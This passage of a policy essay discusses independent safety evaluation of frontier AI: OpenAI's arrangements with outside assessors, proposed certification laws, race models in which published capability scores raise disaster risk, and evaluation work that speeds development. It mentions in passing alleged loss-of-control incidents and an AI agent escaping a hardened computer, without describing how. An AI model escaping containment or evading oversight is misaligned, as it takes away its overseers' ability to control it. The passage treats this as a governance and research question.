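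OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair answer for a first attempt, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic could offer more a month earlier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as less extensive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

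Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's systems safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### From promises to law

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the developers choose who assesses them. In the similarly voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its programme supports that commitment, and that California sued OpenAI that November. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.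 No court has tested this claim yet, but if it is even partly right, outsiders had heard about only a small part of the problem.

Some developers now say they want a legal requirement for safety testing. Anthropic supported state transparency bills such as SB 315 in Illinois, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that they are no longer enough, The Decoder reports. He wants rules modeled on aircraft certification. Qualified third parties would test every frontier system for dangers in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and a government agency could block or withdraw a system.

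Two Californian proposals from 2025 addressed the supply of auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Under the design rule, SB 813's legal protection is a doubtful reward because developers earn it by passing. If certifiers compete for customers, developers may choose the one with the easiest test. AB 1405's register would make it easier to expose bad auditors, but it would not change who hires and pays them.

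### When published results speed up a race

Even a perfectly contained test can do harm through its results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models rivals who must trade off safety against performance. Each rival has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which leaves it with performance x − s. Better performance makes a rival more likely to win. The winner's technology works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

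Suppose the better performer always wins, and each of two rivals considers losing as bad as a disaster. The rival that is behind would give up all safety for a chance of winning. To stay ahead, the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead in capability. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if both know the lead is 0.8, and 90 per cent if they know it is 0.1.

Publishing everyone's capabilities can therefore make disaster more likely. If each rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 42 per cent when both capabilities are public, and 33 per cent when each rival knows only its own. If the rivals didn't know even their own capabilities, they would take full safety precautions.

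The result depends on how decisive a small lead is, which is measured by m. When m is low, luck plays a large part. Two rivals who know they are level each choose a safety of 2/m, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent at m = 20, 50 per cent at m = 4, and zero at m = 2 or below. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in less decisive races, public information is usually safer than private information, because rivals who discover that they are far apart stop cutting corners, while rivals who cannot tell continue to take risks.

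Nobody knows how decisive the race in AI is, but the model can help identify which results to publish with care. When AISI publishes how often each named system breaks into a simulated network, rivals learn how their systems compare. They learn little new when anyone can already buy and test those systems, but the same scores for unreleased systems could show two developers that they are nearly tied.

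Revealing how a system works carries a separate risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader. A report that helped it catch up would remove that restraint. But sharing can calm a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Whether such a deal can hold depends partly on how far behind the laggard is.

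Limited disclosure is the obvious compromise. A regulator and several outside evaluators could see the full results, while the public would learn which dangers the evaluators tested for, whether the system crossed an agreed threshold, and what the evaluators couldn't examine. Developers also need time to repair a flaw before criminals hear of it. OpenAI asks for such a delay in its own principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay should have a fixed end, or the developer could postpone bad news until after the release.

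Reports of failures should be shared more widely than scores. If each of ten developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in contained tests this year, the chance that at least one finds it is 65 per cent, and if they share what they find, all ten can repair it. The same arithmetic that made ten independent releases so dangerous here benefits everyone. Before a report is shared, a trusted third party could remove the company's name and any working attack code, because a report that an agent escaped from a hardened computer also reveals how capable the agent is.

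### Tests that improve the product

Evaluation work can directly speed up AI development. A set of hacking tasks that measures a dangerous skill can also be used to train that skill. A method that explains why a system fails will often help its developer build a better one, as Goodfire's debugging of training runs might.

Safety work that also speeds up development can still be worthwhile, but extra releases can cancel its benefit. Suppose each release has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and developers would make four releases, for a total risk of 7.8 per cent. A new test reduces the risk of each release to 1.5 per cent but also helps developers work faster. If they make five releases instead of four, the total risk falls to 7.3 per cent. If they make six, it rises to 8.7 per cent, and the test has left everyone worse off. A limit on the number of releases would preserve the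 gain.

Funders can also choose work that improves safety more than it speeds up development. They could keep test tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and fund work that finds unauthorised behaviour before funding another ranking of the most capable systems. Tools that do a lot for both safety and speed are harder to decide on. A funder could support them on condition that the developer uses the tool in an agreed test before release and the results go to someone outside the company.
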